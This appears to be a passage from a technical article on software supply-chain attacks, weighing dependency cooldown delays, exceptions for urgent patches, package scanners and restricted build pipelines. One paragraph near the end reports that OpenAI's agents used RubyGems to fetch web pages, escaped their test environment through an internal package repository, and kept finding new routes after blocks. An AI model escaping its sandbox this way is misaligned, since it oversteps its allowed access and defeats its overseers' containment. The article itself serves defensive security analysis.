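| LiteLLM on PyPI, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| axios on npm, 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
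| telnyx on PyPI, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Nx on npm, 2025 | About 4 hours | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| PyTorch's dependency on PyPI, 2022 | About 5 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| event-stream on npm, 2018 | About 2 months | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |

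A one-hour delay avoids one of the nine attacks, a one-day delay avoids six and a seven-day delay avoids seven. Dependabot's three-day default would also avoid six. A one-hour delay still helps because it shortens the exposure. If the 119,000 malicious LiteLLM downloads were spread evenly over time, it would have prevented about 47,000 of them.

The PyTorch result slightly overstates the benefit of cooldowns, because the victims had asked for nightly test builds, and few people who want last night's build would accept a seven-day delay.

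The table omits TanStack because a researcher reported the malicious packages within about half an hour, but npm took hours longer to remove them all. A one-hour delay would have protected users only if their install tool also checked such reports, while a one-day delay would probably have been enough on its own.

Larger samples give similar results. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, who found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week. According to a review on daniakash.pages.dev, a seven-day delay would have blocked 11 of 21 well-known incidents, though some of the other ten did not involve a package registry. GitHub appears to rely on the same review to defend its three-day default. These samples include only attacks that somebody detected and publicized, so they may make detection look faster than it is.

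The XZ Utils backdoor shows the limit of waiting periods most clearly because it got past a real one. Debian normally waits two to ten days before moving a new package version from its development release to its testing release, and the backdoor reached both. With a 35-day cooldown, the backdoor would have been discovered just before the wait ended. Few projects would want to wait that long for every update, and the attacker, Jia Tan, could have kept the backdoor inactive for longer.

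### Cooldowns that did nothing

Most projects did not use Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted it in its first ten months, a period that included the axios attack. Most of the delays they set were seven days. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool, which suggests that many developers will use a cooldown once something prompts them.

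Some developers who turn on a cooldown get no protection. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project because its cooldown setting was misspelled and had no effect. *This week in package management* (2026) describes a developer who had set a minimum age in pnpm but was using a version too old to recognize the setting. pnpm ignored it without warning and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. npm 12 was going to treat unknown settings in its configuration file as errors, which would have exposed such mistakes, but Gooding reports that npm's developers changed this to a warning so that older projects could upgrade more easily.

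Cooldowns also don't cover every installation. Dependabot's applies only to the updates it proposes, so a developer can still install a brand-new version by hand. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that the main install tools for JavaScript, Python and Ruby can now enforce a delay themselves, but those for Go and PHP can't yet. It found no plans to add one to Maven or Gradle, which are used for Java, or to Swift's package manager.

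The tool must also measure a package's age from a date the attacker can't choose. Registries such as npm and PyPI record when they received each file. For components that come straight from a Git repository, a tool may rely on a date the author set, which makes the cooldown much weaker.

### Who detects the attack if everyone waits

The table assumes defenders would have detected each attack just as quickly if everyone had used a cooldown. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* disputes this, arguing that cooldowns work by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others", because people who don't wait get hacked first and raise the alarm.

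Early users do catch some attacks. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM to PyPI, and Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running it. But automated scanners flagged the malicious axios dependency before any axios release used it, an outside researcher reported the TanStack attack, and reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx. If everyone waited to install new releases, the attacks that scanners can recognize would probably surface about as fast as they do now, and some of the others would take longer.

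Scanners can install new packages immediately on everyone else's behalf, provided they are isolated, as StepSecurity's is. The vendor that lost working credentials to Mythos 5's package had not isolated its scanner. npm's new scan also examines every package at least once without needing a victim first.

Datadog Security Labs warns that as cooldowns spread, patient attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. AI agents can wait too, so cooldowns only remove their advantage of speed. A scanner that only monitors what a package does on its first day would miss this malware, so some scanners also have to read the code.

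### Urgent fixes and the PHP patches of October 2026

A cooldown that keeps out malicious releases can also delay security fixes. On October 21, 2026, PHP released emergency patches for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A three-day cooldown without exceptions would have held the patches back until October 24, and a seven-day one until October 28, two days after the break-ins were known.

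Servers usually get PHP itself through operating system updates or container images, so a cooldown on PHP packages would not have delayed the patches. A company that applied the same delay to its container images would have needed an exception for them.

Tools allow exceptions to these delays in several ways. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. Dependabot also overrides pnpm's and Yarn's own delays for those updates. Elixir's package manager lifts the delay automatically when the version a project already uses has a known flaw. With pip, a developer can turn off the delay for a single installation. With Rust's package manager, whose delay is still experimental, the developer names the exact version to accept, and the package manager records the choice in the lockfile.

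Some tools also keep a permanent list of exempt packages, which is riskier because an attacker who takes over a listed package faces no delay. Exceptions that depend on a published security advisory are safer than ones that depend on a developer's judgment, since anyone who controls a package can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. But they work only if someone has published the advisory and the tool has retrieved it.

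Most projects install fixes so slowly that a cooldown of a few days makes little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java packages on Maven. Projects that used Dependabot's security updates took a median of 73.2 days to adopt a fixed release, compared with 10.4 days for projects set up for routine version updates. In the first group, most of the delay came before a person or tool had proposed the update. Dependabot now delays routine version updates by three days by default, which would matter to the second group. That group may have had more attentive maintainers, so the two-month difference can't be attributed to the setting alone.

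### Builds with restricted networks and few secrets

If a malicious package gets past all of these defenses and runs in a build pipeline, the remaining protection is to keep useful credentials out of that job and block connections that could send them out. To steal a credential, the attacker needs both a useful one in that particular job and a connection out of it.

GitHub has begun to address the second requirement in its build service. GitHub says its new network firewall logs every outgoing connection but can't yet block any, so for now it can help people investigate a theft but not prevent one. In June 2026, GitHub also limited the ability of less trusted jobs to change the cache that release jobs use, which closes the route the attacker took into TanStack's pipeline. Another change that month stops the usual download step from fetching a stranger's code in jobs that run with the project's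 permissions, unless the project opts out. The hackerbot-claw and prt-scan campaigns had looked for projects with that kind of weakness.

Network access is hard to block completely because most builds have to reach a package registry. OpenAI's agents used RubyGems to fetch and store web pages, and others got out of their test environment through the company's internal package repository. Persistent agents can also get around network limits over time. OpenAI's agents kept finding new routes after the company blocked the old ones.

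Repeated attempts help an attacker much less when a job holds few secrets, because no number of attempts will find a credential that isn't there. Datadog's pipeline ran hackerbot-claw's command, but the job had no important secrets to steal. LiteLLM's pipeline ran a poisoned scanner with access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and two malicious releases followed. A job that tests or scans code doesn't need publishing credentials. A release job does need a credential to upload packages, but on npm that credential can be limited to staging, so a maintainer would still have to approve any release that malware uploaded with it.
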